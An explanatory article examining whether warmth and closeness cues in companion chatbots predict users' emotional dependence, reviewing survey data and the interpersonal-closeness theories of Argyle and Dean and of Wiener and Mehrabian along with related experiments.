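# Closeness cues and emotional dependence on companion chatbots: what the theories of Argyle and Dean and of Wiener and Mehrabian imply for safeguards

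## What is being claimed about closeness cues and dependence on chatbots?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some products are made almost entirely for these purposes. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a report on American teenagers, gives CHAI, Character.AI, Nomi and Replika as examples, and notes that such platforms may present their chatbots as virtual friends, confidants or even therapists.

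Much of the appeal of companion chatbots comes from closeness cues, which are features of wording, voice, appearance or timing that signal warmth or nearness. A chatbot's messages may contain the user's first name, a joke, the word "we", or a claim to have missed the user since yesterday. They also arrive within seconds, at any hour.

In the 1960s, Michael Argyle and Janet Dean described how two people use gaze, distance and smiling to keep closeness at a comfortable level, and Morton Wiener and Albert Mehrabian described how a speaker's choice of words signals closeness. Neither pair wrote about emotional dependence. The claim made today is that closeness cues predict dependence, meaning that users are more likely to become dependent on a chatbot if its manner is warmer and more human. That claim involves more steps than it seems to, and people who make it do not always mean the same thing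 by "predict".

### Who uses chatbots for company, and how much

Estimates range from 4% to 80%, mostly because pollsters asked different questions and surveyed different age groups.

Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University, classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as "companion users". But it counts anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Rainie and Husser (2026), who led the survey, report in its full tables that 66% of these users had entertained themselves with AI, 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Those who had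 turned to it when lonely make up about 5% of American adults who use the internet, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship. The two surveys probably differ more in how they define companionship than in the behaviour they found.

Younger people do more of this. One in five US adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 16% of American teenagers use AI for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion.

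The very high figures come from surveys that ask whether someone has ever tried an AI companion. Common Sense Media found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had done so, according to Spark and Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports that four in five people aged 18 to 24 in the UK have tried one, and that roughly half of those are regular users.

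American companion users mostly use general assistants rather than specialised companion apps. When Rainie and Husser asked them which chatbot they used most, 54% named ChatGPT, 27% named Google's Gemini and 1% named Character.AI. The broad definition of companion use inflates the share of general assistants somewhat, since it includes many people who use ChatGPT for amusement and feel nothing for it. A rule that covered only apps sold as companions would still miss a lot of companion use. Two thirds of the same respondents communicate with AI mostly by text and only 12% mostly by voice, which is a problem for any theory that starts from gaze and physical distance.

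MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* summarises a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions. It found that 42% logged on a few times a week and 15% every day, and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour. Only 12% had come to the apps to cope with loneliness. Most regular users therefore have a moderate habit, though such figures are of little use for understanding the few heaviest users.

### What counts as emotional dependence

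Emotional dependence on a chatbot means feeling a need for it and distress when separated from it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured both feelings together, on a scale from 1 to 5, in 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The average score after the first week was 1.45. Most people who chat with a general assistant for a few minutes a day have very little emotional dependence on it, at least early on.

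Researchers measure dependence by asking people how far they agree with a set of statements. The questionnaire for young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) includes "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" and a statement that losing access would be unbearable. The typical answer to the second was 1 out of 5, the lowest possible, while typical answers to the statement that AI chatbots are exciting were 4 or higher. Few of these young adults used chatbots for companionship, and their answers show that people can be much more enthusiastic about chatbots than dependent on them.

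The item about availability is weak because a student with an essay due could agree with it without feeling any bond. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) comes closer to measuring emotional dependence. Its questionnaire includes an item about being "afraid of losing the emotional connection with the AI" and a reverse-worded item about feeling no distress if the interaction could not continue.

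Other questionnaires use the word "dependency" for items that measure something milder. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), the items for "relationship dependency" cover sharing private details, treating the model as "a genuine companion", feeling less alone and having a richer social life. Someone could agree with all four and still recover quickly from losing the chatbot. These items describe companionship, which researchers can measure separately. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) presents a scale for it, which its developers checked against several other measures, including how far users credit their companion with a mind.

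Heavy use is also different from dependence. Among the daily AI users in Rainie and Husser's tables, 58% agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI, and 24% disagreed. The 58% needs careful interpretation too, because "daily" covers use for any purpose and "personal loss" is a mild phrase. Asked in the same survey how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% of all companion users said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all.

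Some scales blur this distinction. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, uses a seven-item measure of "chatbot intensity". It includes minutes per day and whether chatting is part of the daily routine, but also whether the user would be sorry if the chatbots were gone. Because that last item is itself a possible sign of emotional dependence, any correlation between "intensity" and dependence would partly reflect overlap in what is being measured.

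*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction between liking and wanting from research on motivation. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it or keep it going. The two usually occur together, but dependence can emerge when a person goes on wanting something that pleases them less and less. A user who enjoys every chat with a chatbot but would drop it for a better one shows the opposite pattern.

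Healthy attachment is harder to distinguish from dependence. Kirk and colleagues point out that early excitement also fades in good human relationships, while the attachment deepens and brings benefits. Their main marker of attachment is separation distress, which they measured as the sadness people felt when conversations ended. But people also feel sad at the end of a good holiday. Sadness at parting shows that a bond exists, but a sadness rating cannot show whether the bond has become a need that leaves the person worse off.

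Compulsive use, finally, concerns control over behaviour more than feeling. Fang and colleagues measured it on a separate scale called problematic use, which covers excessive and compulsive use that harms a person physically, mentally or socially. In the sense used here, someone who chats for ten minutes each evening and dreads the company shutting the service down is emotionally dependent, but someone who opens an app forty times a day out of restlessness and feels no tie to the chatbot is not.

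### The chain from cue to harm

Spelled out, the worry about companion chatbots has five steps:

1. The chatbot produces closeness cues.
2. The user feels close to the chatbot, or feels that someone is there.
3. Over repeated contact, the user becomes attached.
4. The attachment turns into emotional dependence.
5. The dependence harms the user, for instance by crowding out other people.

The 1960s theories of Argyle and Dean and of Wiener and Mehrabian concern cues and the feeling of closeness within an encounter. They don't explain how a bond builds up over weeks, why some people come to need it, or how that need affects the rest of their lives. Even the link from cues to closeness is less certain than it sounds, since Argyle and Dean expected people to back away from closeness that went past the comfortable level.

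There is decent evidence that chatbots produce these cues, and that newer models produce more of them. Kirk and colleagues ran 100 prompts through 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another model score the answers from 0 to 10 for "relationship-seeking behaviour", which means presenting itself as human-like and acting to build a bond with the user. The average score rose by about one point a year. These were leading general models, so the trend does not depend on apps marketed as companions.

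In the Elon survey, reported by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 36% of companion users felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool, and 43% agreed that AI understands them as a person. The survey doesn't show how much these feelings come from closeness cues. A chatbot that listens patiently and gives good advice might produce them even in fairly plain prose.

The argument most often skips ahead in its later steps. Attachment does not always harm people. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) describes a survey by Liu and others in which attachment to a chatbot was associated with higher well-being but also with a less clear sense of self. *Living with AI Companions*, by contrast, reports that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with people. The last step needs this kind of result, but the predictor here is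 companionship, which is easy to confuse with dependence, as the paper's intensity scale shows.

A particular cue does harm only if every step in the chain holds. It might increase the feeling of closeness without deepening attachment, or deepen an attachment that is good for the user. Each step therefore needs its own evidence.

### What "predictor" can mean

In a study's title, "predicts" usually means only that two things are correlated, sometimes with one measured earlier than the other. In everyday speech, people easily take it to mean "causes", so that changing the first thing would change the second. The word also has a practical sense between these two, familiar from medicine, in which a predictor is a sign that helps identify people at risk, whatever the cause.

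In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not, but Gault quotes the researchers' warning that they cannot determine whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. Similarly, in the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that people who trusted the chatbot more, or saw it more as a friend, were more emotionally dependent after four weeks. But they asked about trust and friendship at the end of the study, so dependence could equally have come first, and they offer these results as hypotheses for later trials to test.

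A closeness cue could predict emotional dependence without causing it. Suppose, as an invented example, that an app with 1,000 users offers a warm persona and a plain one. Half the users are lonely, and 400 of those 500 pick the warm persona, compared with 100 of the 500 who are not lonely. Suppose also that 20% of lonely users and 5% of the others become dependent, whichever persona they have. Then 85 of the 500 people with the warm persona will be dependent (80 lonely, 5 not), compared with 40 of the 500 with the plain one. The rate is about twice as high among people with the warm persona, but removing that persona would leave the total unchanged at 125.

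The example has some basis in practice, because some users do choose their chatbot's cues. In Rainie and Husser's tables, 28% of companion users had told their chatbot how to treat or respond to them, and 16% had set its personality traits. Among daily users, the shares were 44% and 24%.

Dependence can also make a chatbot warmer without anyone changing a setting. Fabes and colleagues stress that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so people are partly responding to a version of it that their own earlier messages helped create. A user who is already dependent, and whose messages show it, may get warmer replies. Chat logs would then show warmth and dependence together, even though the dependence produced the warmth. To tell whether warmth causes dependence, researchers need a trial that randomly assigns who gets the warm chatbot.

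The right safeguard depends on which sense of "predictor" holds. If closeness cues cause emotional dependence, toning them down should prevent some of it. If they are only a sign of dependence, toning them down would not help the 125 people in the example. But the company could still look for people who need help first among the 500 users who chose the warm persona, where it would find 85 of the 125.

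## How do people keep closeness comfortable, according to Argyle and Dean?

Argyle and Dean argue that people want a certain amount of closeness and back away from more. *Proxemics*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of strangers in a lift, who cannot stand farther apart and so avoid facing each other or making eye contact.

If people treat chatbots the same way, extra warmth could put users off as easily as draw them in. Whether they treat chatbots this way depends on how well the theory describes people and how much of it requires another person.

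### The theory step by step

Argyle and Dean (1965), in *Eye-Contact, Distance and Affiliation*, assumed that people both seek and avoid closeness in every encounter. They seek it because they want company and feedback on how they are coming across, and they avoid it because too much makes them anxious. The equilibrium level is the degree of closeness at which these two tendencies balance.

By intimacy, Argyle and Dean mean the closeness of an encounter, which people express through several kinds of behaviour at once. In *Male and Female Visual Behavior as a Function of Distance and Duration*, a 1972 doctoral thesis that tested the theory, Aiello mentions eye contact, physical distance, smiling, how personal the topic is, touch, gestures and the angle at which people face each other. Two commuters may stand chest to chest and still have little intimacy, because they look at their phones and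 say nothing.

Aiello points out that the theory resembles the psychologist Neal Miller's 1944 analysis of conflict, in which attraction and fear both grow as someone nears a goal, but fear grows faster. To see why this produces a stable level of intimacy, let x stand for the intimacy of a conversation and suppose, using invented numbers, that one person's urge to approach is 8 + 0.2x and their urge to avoid is 0.6x. The two urges are equal when x is 20. At 15, approach (11) outweighs avoidance (9), so the person tries to get closer and intimacy rises towards 20. At 23, avoidance (13.8) outweighs approach (12.6), so the person retreats and intimacy falls back towards 20.

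Suppose that the 20 points come from four components and that a woman moves her chair closer to a colleague because the room is noisy.

| Component (invented scores) | Before | She moves closer | He adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical closeness | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Eye contact | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Smiling | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Personal topic | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Total intimacy | 20 | 23 | 20 |

Her colleague looks at her a little less and changes the subject from his divorce to his holiday, which brings the total back to 20. This is compensation: responding to a change in closeness with a change in the opposite direction. It should also happen when closeness drops, so two friends at opposite ends of a long table should look at each other and smile more than usual.

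Argyle and Dean required only that at least one other component change, without specifying which, so their theory is hard to refute. If an experimenter moves a chair closer and finds no change in eye contact, the participant may have smiled less or leaned back instead.

Sometimes people cannot adjust enough, and then they feel uncomfortable or leave. Aiello cites studies in which a stranger sat down very close to people reading in a library. The readers leaned away, shielded themselves or left. He also cites measurements of heart rate and skin conductance, which show that people are more aroused when someone is nearer. These measurements fit the idea that closeness produces anxiety, though excitement can also raise heart rate.

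People also seem to differ in how much closeness they prefer. *Stability of Nonverbal Immediacy Behaviors* (1973) compared how people behaved in two interviews held either 25 minutes or a week apart. Their distance, eye contact and body orientation were about as stable over the week as over the 25 minutes. Those who kept a greater distance also appeared more anxious, as one would expect if their avoidance was stronger.

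### The experiments of 1965

Argyle and Dean reported two experiments of their own, and Aiello describes both. In one, disguised as a study of perception, they asked people to stand "as close as is comfortable to see well". People stood farthest from a man whose eyes were open, nearer when he shut them, and nearest to a life-size photograph of his face. This suggests that being looked at is part of what makes closeness uncomfortable. But a photograph differs from a man in other ways too, since people can't embarrass it or intrude on it.

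In the other experiment, participants talked with a confederate, someone secretly working for the experimenters. The two sat at right angles, 2, 6 or 10 feet apart, and talked for three minutes at a time. The confederate gazed steadily at the participant's eyes, did about half of the talking and kept a pleasant or neutral expression. One observer timed the eye contact with a stopwatch while another counted the participant's glances. The closer the two sat, the less eye contact they made and the shorter the participant's glances were.

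Other researchers found the same pattern. O'Connor (1987), in *Distinguishing Among Models of Nonverbal Exchange*, cites experiments by Goldberg, Kiesler and Collins (1969) and by Coutts and Ledden (1977), in which people who sat close to a confederate looked at him less than people who sat farther away.

O'Connor also ran an experiment in which men discussed a moral dilemma with a male confederate who sat either 3.5 feet away or 10 inches away, which is closer than most people would choose. At 10 inches, the men compensated in their own behaviour, whether the confederate had moved his chair there himself or the room and the experimenter's instructions had forced him to sit there. They thought worse of him only if he had chosen the position. People apparently compensate for unwanted physical closeness even when they don't blame the other person for it.

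Personal topics may have a similar effect. Aiello cites an experiment by Exline and colleagues, also from 1965, in which people looked less at an interviewer after embarrassing questions than after inoffensive ones. Compensation predicts this if embarrassing questions make a conversation more intimate. But Aiello also reports that people make less eye contact when discussing something difficult, so some participants may just have been thinking about what to say.

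All of this assumes that eye contact makes people feel closer. *Eye contact and intimacy*, a thesis from Duke University, tested that assumption. Women spent three minutes in silence with a female confederate, either looking into her eyes, looking at her hand or following no instruction except to keep quiet. Those who had made eye contact reported more empathy and more positive feeling towards her, and were more willing to tell her intimate details about their lives. They reported feeling closer even though Argyle and Dean's theory might lead one to expect them to retreat in other ways from so much eye contact with a stranger. This may be because the experimenter's instructions made the staring less awkward.

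### The dispute over measurement

Critics of the 1965 conversation experiment suspected that its main result came from errors by the observers. Participants had changed seats between conversations, so when they sat farther from the confederate, they also sat farther from the person judging their gaze. Patterson (1975) discussed this objection in *Eye Contact and Distance*. From farther away, an observer finds it harder to tell whether someone is looking at another person's eyes or ear, and may count both as eye contact. Eye contact would then appear to increase with distance even if people didn't look at each other more.

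There was evidence for this. Aiello reports that Stephenson and Rutter (1970) found observers more often mistook other looks for eye contact as distance grew. Chapman (1975), in *Eye Contact, Physical Proximity, and Laughter*, mentions a second 1970 study with a similar result.

Argyle replied that people in real conversations normally look either at someone's eyes or well away from them, so ambiguous looks are rare. The confederates in the critics' studies had looked at ties, ears and shoulders on a schedule, which Chapman says drew severe criticism. Stephenson and Rutter were among those who had raised the objection. In 1973, they and a third colleague used zoom lenses and a split screen to avoid the problem, and found that eye contact did increase with distance. Their study is some of the best evidence against the objection, although it covered only one setting.

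A later criticism was that pairs do not jointly manage their eye contact. Researchers reanalysed three experiments on the theory and found that people's eyes met only as often as chance would predict from how much each person looked. For example, if one person looks 60% of the time and the other 50%, and neither responds to when the other is looking, their eyes will meet 30% of the time.

This is less of a problem for the idea of compensation than it may seem, because a person who looks away when someone sits too close is still compensating, whether or not the other person is looking. In the 1965 conversation experiment, the confederate looked at the participant the whole time, so the amount of eye contact was the time the participant spent looking back.

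The possibility that people look mainly to get information is harder to rule out. Someone ten feet away is more difficult to read than someone two feet away, so a speaker may need to look longer to see how the listener has taken a remark. This would explain the main 1965 result without any anxiety or equilibrium level. Chapman raises this possibility but finds it less plausible than his own explanation of the evidence.

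### Aiello's test with men and women

Aiello designed his thesis experiment to avoid the observer problem. The student always sat in the same seat and the interviewer took a different one for each distance, so the observers stayed equally far from the student. Aiello also thought the confederate's constant stare in earlier studies was unnatural, so his two interviewers, both male students, practised for thirty hours until they could hold a friendly conversation while looking at someone either about 85% or 15% of the time.

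Each student discussed the voting age with an interviewer at 2.5, 6.5 or 10.5 feet. Observers behind one-way mirrors recorded two three-minute periods, one at each level of interviewer gaze. Aiello discarded 11 of the 131 interviews because the interviewer had looked or talked too much or too little. The remaining students looked towards the interviewer's eyes for these average times, out of 180 seconds.

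| Distance | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 feet | 70.6 seconds | 104.5 seconds |
| 6.5 feet | 97.8 seconds | 124.8 seconds |
| 10.5 feet | 127.0 seconds | 105.9 seconds |

The men looked more as the distance grew, as Argyle and Dean had predicted. The women did so only up to 6.5 feet. At 10.5 feet they looked less, although under the theory more gaze should have made up for the greater distance. The observers were equally far away throughout, so their eyesight cannot explain the men's result or the difference between the sexes.

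Aiello concluded that compensation works only up to a certain distance, and that this limit is shorter for women than for men. The students' comments support him. One man called 2.5 feet "ridiculously close", and men described ten feet as comfortable. Women were more likely to feel that an interviewer who sat ten feet away was rejecting them or treating them as inferior. At 10.5 feet, women returned 64% of the interviewer's gaze in the first period but only 39% in the second. At 2.5 feet, the share they returned rose from 54% to 64%. It seems that when an encounter is too distant, some people stop trying to make it closer and lose interest.

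Both interviewers were men, so every woman in the study talked to someone of the other sex. Aiello doubted that this mattered, because he had found in an earlier study that women at 10 feet looked as much at men as at women. The result comes from American psychology students around 1970, so the exact distances may not hold for anyone else.

The results of his other manipulation fit the theory badly. When the interviewer cut his gaze from 85% to 15%, students should have made up for the lost closeness. Instead, they talked for 70 seconds, down from 88 in the first period, and looked at him for 38% of the time they were speaking, down from 46%. Tiredness does not explain the drop in talking, because students who had the two periods in the opposite order talked for about 78 seconds in both. The students had reciprocated the interviewer's withdrawal, meaning that they answered a change in closeness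 with a change in the same direction.

### When several signs of closeness rise together

Chapman found a clearer case of closeness rising on several measures at once. He tested 80 seven-year-olds in same-sex pairs, in a mobile laboratory parked at their schools. The children sat facing each other, either 2.7 or 5.5 feet apart, and listened through headphones to a funny story and a comic song, lasting about 13 minutes in total. Both children listened in half of the pairs, but in the rest the experimenters pretended that one headset was broken so that only one child could listen.

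When both children listened, those who sat closer made more eye contact, averaging about 147 seconds compared with 100 at the greater distance. Chapman chose one child in each pair as the main participant, and these children smiled more when they sat closer and laughed for longer, about 22 seconds compared with 11. When only one child could hear the recording, distance made almost no difference to eye contact, which averaged 104 seconds at the shorter distance and 102 at the longer.

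The observers also looked for other signs of compensation, such as the children turning or leaning away, and saw none. The children who laughed and made eye contact most tended to lean forward. This counts against the usual defence of the theory, that people did compensate but the experimenter measured the wrong thing.

Chapman argued that Argyle and Dean had wrongly assumed a fixed level of intimacy for each encounter. He thought children who were enjoying something together became comfortable with more and more closeness as the session went on, especially if they sat near each other. His data support this only weakly. Eye contact, laughter and smiling tended to be higher in the second half of the sessions, but the differences were not statistically significant, and only ten pairs listened together at each distance.

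A simpler explanation is that the children were not having a conversation. They had no need to check how their words were being received, so greater distance gave them no reason to look more. Chapman acknowledged this possibility, but it would explain only why the usual effect disappeared when one child listened, not why it reversed when both did.

Chapman also noticed that the children often stared at each other just before a punchline and looked away as they began to laugh. He suggested that laughter gives people a moment's relief when closeness becomes too intense. If so, people could compensate from second to second while the encounter as a whole became more intimate. He based this suggestion on informal observation and did not test it.

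Letting the equilibrium level rise during an encounter saves the theory but makes it hard to test. A fall in closeness after someone moves nearer can be read as compensation, and a rise as a higher equilibrium level, so any result fits unless researchers can measure the level separately. Chapman complained that nobody had defined intimacy precisely. O'Connor makes a similar point about the approach and avoidance forces, which Argyle and Dean never explained in detail. He quotes Cappella and Greene, who called the forces "useful only in post hoc interpretations", and reports that researchers soon abandoned the model once they had found reciprocation. They replaced it with models meant to predict both compensation and reciprocation.

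The basic effect persisted. Wada (1990), in *The effect of interpersonal distance change on nonverbal behaviors*, asked 36 Japanese undergraduates to interact in same-sex pairs and changed the distance between them. The results generally supported the theory, but pairs who were already very intimate did not compensate for a change in distance through eye contact or how long they smiled.

Together, these studies suggest that compensation does occur, but far from always. It appears most reliably when someone sits unusually close to a stranger during a conversation. It is weaker or absent between people who know each other well, and children laughing together can respond to closeness with more closeness.

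### Who regulates closeness with a chatbot?

Argyle and Dean described two people, each of whom can feel too close and create more distance. If one leans in too far, the other leans back. They have to settle at a level both can tolerate, so each person's discomfort limits how close the other can get.

A chatbot has no such discomfort. It gives a cooler reply only if its designer built or trained it to, or if the user asked for one, so only the user and the designer set the level of closeness. This is an inference from the theory, since Argyle and Dean did not study machines or ask what happens when one party has no limit of its own.

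Suppose someone sends fifty affectionate messages in an evening. A friend would eventually answer more briefly, change the subject or go to bed. A chatbot tuned to match the user's tone may answer the fiftieth message as warmly as the first. The friend's withdrawal might hurt, but it also ends the exchange, and the chatbot has no equivalent unless its designer adds one.

Text has no gaze or physical distance, but users can still regulate closeness by writing shorter replies, choosing less personal topics, telling the chatbot to be more formal or closing the app. Doing so doesn't risk anyone's disapproval, which may make it easier to keep closeness comfortable with a chatbot than with a person.

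Users may also be comfortable with more closeness with a chatbot than with a person. In the first experiment of 1965, people stood closest to the photograph, which could not see them. If users feel less exposed to a machine, their urge to avoid closeness should be weaker. With the invented numbers above, reducing avoidance from 0.6x to 0.4x would move the equilibrium level from 20 to 40. Loneliness could also raise the level by strengthening the urge to approach. Increasing approach from 8 + 0.2x to 12 + 0.2x, with avoidance at its original strength, would move the level from 20 to 30.

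The direction of these changes follows from the theory, but their sizes are not meaningful. It is less clear that people respond to a chatbot as they do to a photograph. A chatbot answers, remembers and may ask personal questions, and some users could find that as exposing as being looked at by a person.

Even a very high equilibrium level is not emotional dependence. The theory predicts how comfortable people feel during an encounter and how they adjust when something disturbs that comfort, not whether they will need the other party afterwards. The experiments were also too short to detect such a need. Argyle and Dean's conversations lasted three minutes at each distance, and Aiello's interviews 10 to 15 minutes.

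The theory predicts that if a chatbot becomes warmer than a user likes, the user will become cooler, for instance by writing less or avoiding personal topics. Researchers could test this. But compensation may be weakest among the users who cause most concern. Wada's very intimate pairs did not compensate with their eyes or their smiles, and a person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year has more in common with them than with a student meeting an interviewer for the first time.

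## What did Wiener and Mehrabian mean by immediacy, and does it show in text?

Wiener and Mehrabian used "verbal immediacy" to mean how directly a speaker's wording ties the speaker to the listener and the topic. The subtitle of their *Language within language* (1968) calls immediacy "a channel in verbal communication", though people often summarise their work as being about eye contact and body language.

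Mehrabian extended the idea to posture, distance and gaze in separate work, and this became known as nonverbal immediacy. Researchers measure it with questionnaires such as the *Nonverbal Immediacy Scale-Observer Report (NIS-O)*, whose items cover leaning towards people, smiling, touching them and looking at them while talking. A text-only chatbot can do none of these things, though one that speaks could score well on the item about vocal variety.

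Verbal and nonverbal immediacy rest on the same principle. As Rocca (2023) explains in *Immediacy in the Classroom*, Mehrabian held that people move towards what they like and avoid what they dislike. They can do this through where they place a chair or which pronoun they use. The original theory therefore applies to text chatbots more directly than Argyle and Dean's does, though anyone who thinks immediacy is only about eye contact will miss this.

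### How wording signals closeness

Bradac, Bowers and Courtright (1979), in *Three Language Variables in Communication Research*, reviewed the early evidence on immediacy and illustrated the concept with five sentences about a party. The most immediate is "We certainly will enjoy the party." The least immediate is "I think you must enjoy the beef Wellington at that party with me." The least immediate sentence separates "we" into "you" and "me", replaces "certainly" with "I think" and "the party" with "that party", limits the enjoyment to one dish, and uses "must" to make it an obligation.

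Their review lists six features that make wording more or less immediate:

- **Mutuality.** "Dave and I cooked" presents two people doing something jointly, while "I cooked with Dave" makes one of them an addition.
- **Pointing words.** Mehrabian, in *Silent Messages*, asks what difference in attitude is implied by "I like those people" rather than "I like these people". "Those" puts them farther away.
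- **Tense.** The present tense is more immediate than the past.
- **Order of mention.** Speakers tend to name what they feel close to earlier in a list.
- **Willingness.** "I want to visit her" is more immediate than "I must visit her".
- **Certainty.** "Bob and I will come" is more immediate than "Bob and I may come".

Each feature can also have an innocent explanation. Someone who says "I liked the film" may use the past tense only because the film is over. The choice of words is revealing only where the speaker could just as easily have chosen the other form.

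### Two replies with the same content

Suppose a user has asked a chatbot for help with a wedding speech and a train journey. The chatbot might reply, "I like this speech. Tomorrow we'll practise it and look at trains. I want to hear the new ending, and it will make your sister laugh." Or it might reply, "I liked that speech. Tomorrow you'll look at trains and practise it with me. I have to hear the new ending, and it may make your sister laugh."

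Giving one point for each immediate choice produces these scores.

| Feature | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mutuality | "we'll practise it" (1) | "practise it with me" (0) |
| Pointing words | "this speech" (1) | "that speech" (0) |
| Tense | "I like" (1) | "I liked" (0) |
| Order of mention | speech, then trains (1) | trains, then speech (0) |
| Willingness | "I want to hear" (1) | "I have to hear" (0) |
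| Certainty | "it will make" (1) | "it may make" (0) |
| Total | 6 | 0 |

Both replies contain the same plan and praise, without endearments or emojis, but the first sounds like a friend's and the second sounds dutiful.

An obvious weakness of the scoring is that it treats all six features as equally important. A reply with "we", "this" and "want" would score 3, and so would a reply that used the present tense, mentioned the speech first and said "will", but the first would probably feel much closer. Certainty is also more than a matter of style, because "will" makes a stronger claim than "may", and the chatbot has no way of knowing whether the sister will laugh.

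OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows how ChatGPT might answer a request for job interview tips with its warmth setting turned up or down. The warmer reply begins "You've got this", while the cooler one begins "Preparation should include company research" and never uses the word "you". These differences in wording fit the theory, but the replies also differ in content, since the warmer one adds reassurance and leaves out the advice to research the company. Warmth is therefore a broader idea than immediacy, and experiments that vary a chatbot's warmth usually vary several things at once.

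### The evidence up to 1979

A review by Bradac and colleagues found consistent evidence that people use more immediate wording about things and people they like. In a 1966 experiment by Mehrabian and Wiener, participants who imagined writing to a person they liked used more immediate language than those who imagined writing to a person they disliked. The review cites four other studies that support this conclusion. Imagined letters are not ideal evidence, since participants may have written what they thought an affectionate letter should sound like.

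Stress seems to make wording less immediate. In one study, journalism students who believed that administrators were threatening their programme used fewer first-person pronouns than other students writing on the same topic. Conville (1975) found an almost perfect inverse relationship between anxiety and immediacy. Hart found that Richard Nixon's language was less immediate in situations that were uncomfortable for him.

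In several of Mehrabian's experiments, people took immediate wording as a sign that the speaker felt positively. Conville found that people also judged more immediate speakers to be more competent and of better character, but his is the only study the review cites for this.

Bradac and colleagues also suggest that immediacy can backfire. Immediate wording should make a speaker and listener seem more alike when the speaker agrees with the listener, but less alike when the speaker disagrees. They base this prediction on a theory about how people keep their likes and dislikes consistent, but describe no experiment that tested it for immediacy.

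Both dislike and stress reduce immediacy, so stiff wording could be a sign of either. Bradac and colleagues predict that a minister consoling a new widow will often fail, partly because stress makes the minister's language less immediate. A chatbot's wording doesn't stiffen in this way unless its training makes it do so. In a crisis, a chatbot could therefore sound closer than a frightened friend who cares a great deal. This follows from the theory, but the early studies didn't test it because they were all about people.

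The review also contains two warnings about method. Researchers had measured immediacy inconsistently, so what one called "high" might fall within another's "low" range. Most had also compared only two levels, which is too few to reveal a curve. As an invented example, suppose listeners' liking for a speaker is 3 at low immediacy, 6 at medium and 4 at high. Comparing low with medium would show a large benefit, comparing low with high would show a small benefit, and comparing medium with high would show harm. None of these comparisons alone would show that liking rises and then falls.

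### Does the "93 percent" figure mean that text is cold?

In Mehrabian's formula, liking is 7% verbal, 38% vocal and 55% facial. The formula is the source of the claim that 93% of communication is nonverbal, which would leave little room for closeness in text if it were true. Other writers still repeat the figure. For example, Fontenot (2023), in *Nonverbal communication and social cognition*, credits Mehrabian with estimating that as much as 93% of the emotional meaning of messages is transmitted nonverbally.

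*How Much Social Meaning Is Nonverbal?* describes the two 1967 studies behind the formula. In one, two speakers recorded nine single words, such as "honey", "maybe" and "terrible", in positive, neutral and negative tones. Listeners judged the speaker's attitude, and tone mattered more than the word when they paid attention to both. In the other, listeners heard only the word "maybe" in different tones while looking at photographs of different facial expressions, and the face mattered more than the voice.

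These experiments tested what people believe when a word, a voice and a face conflict. A text conversation has no voice or face to contradict the words, so readers have to judge the writer's attitude from the words and from clues such as punctuation and timing. The experiments also could not measure verbal immediacy, because a single word has no order of mention and "maybe" has no pronoun or tense. Mehrabian warns that the formula applies only when people talk about their feelings or attitudes.

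There is direct evidence that people can create closeness in writing. Bello, Brandau and Horne (2020), in *The Enhancement of Verbal Immediacy in Online University Classes*, asked 194 students for examples of their online instructors' writing that had created a sense of closeness. The researchers sorted a subset of these examples into 13 categories. Because they asked only for examples that had worked, the study doesn't show how often written messages create closeness or how strong the feeling is.

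### Experiments on chatbot wording

*It seemed like an annoying woman* (Vanderlyn, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to Wiener and Mehrabian's ideas. The researchers wrote three versions of a chatbot that answered students' questions about exam registration, and 127 people each talked to one version. All three gave the same information. One was empathetic and often said "I" and "you", one was matter-of-fact and said "I" half as often, and one used impersonal sentences with no pronouns.

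On a five-point scale, people rated the empathetic version 0.94 points and the matter-of-fact version 0.77 points more human-like than the impersonal one. But they liked only the empathetic version significantly more. The matter-of-fact version addressed users directly but also scolded them, for example with "You have to pay attention to registration deadlines!" In Wiener and Mehrabian's terms, "you" signals closeness to the listener, while "have to" signals distance. It seems that direct address can make a chatbot more human-like without making it more likeable.

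Users' comments suggest that pronouns made some of the difference. Thirteen people who talked to the empathetic version said its use of "I" made it seem human, compared with two who talked to the matter-of-fact version. Another participant wrote, "Using you made me feel like it cared." Most people, however, found the pronoun use natural or noticed nothing unusual, even when the chatbot used no pronouns. The empathetic version also apologised and expressed sympathy, so its higher ratings cannot be credited to pronouns alone.

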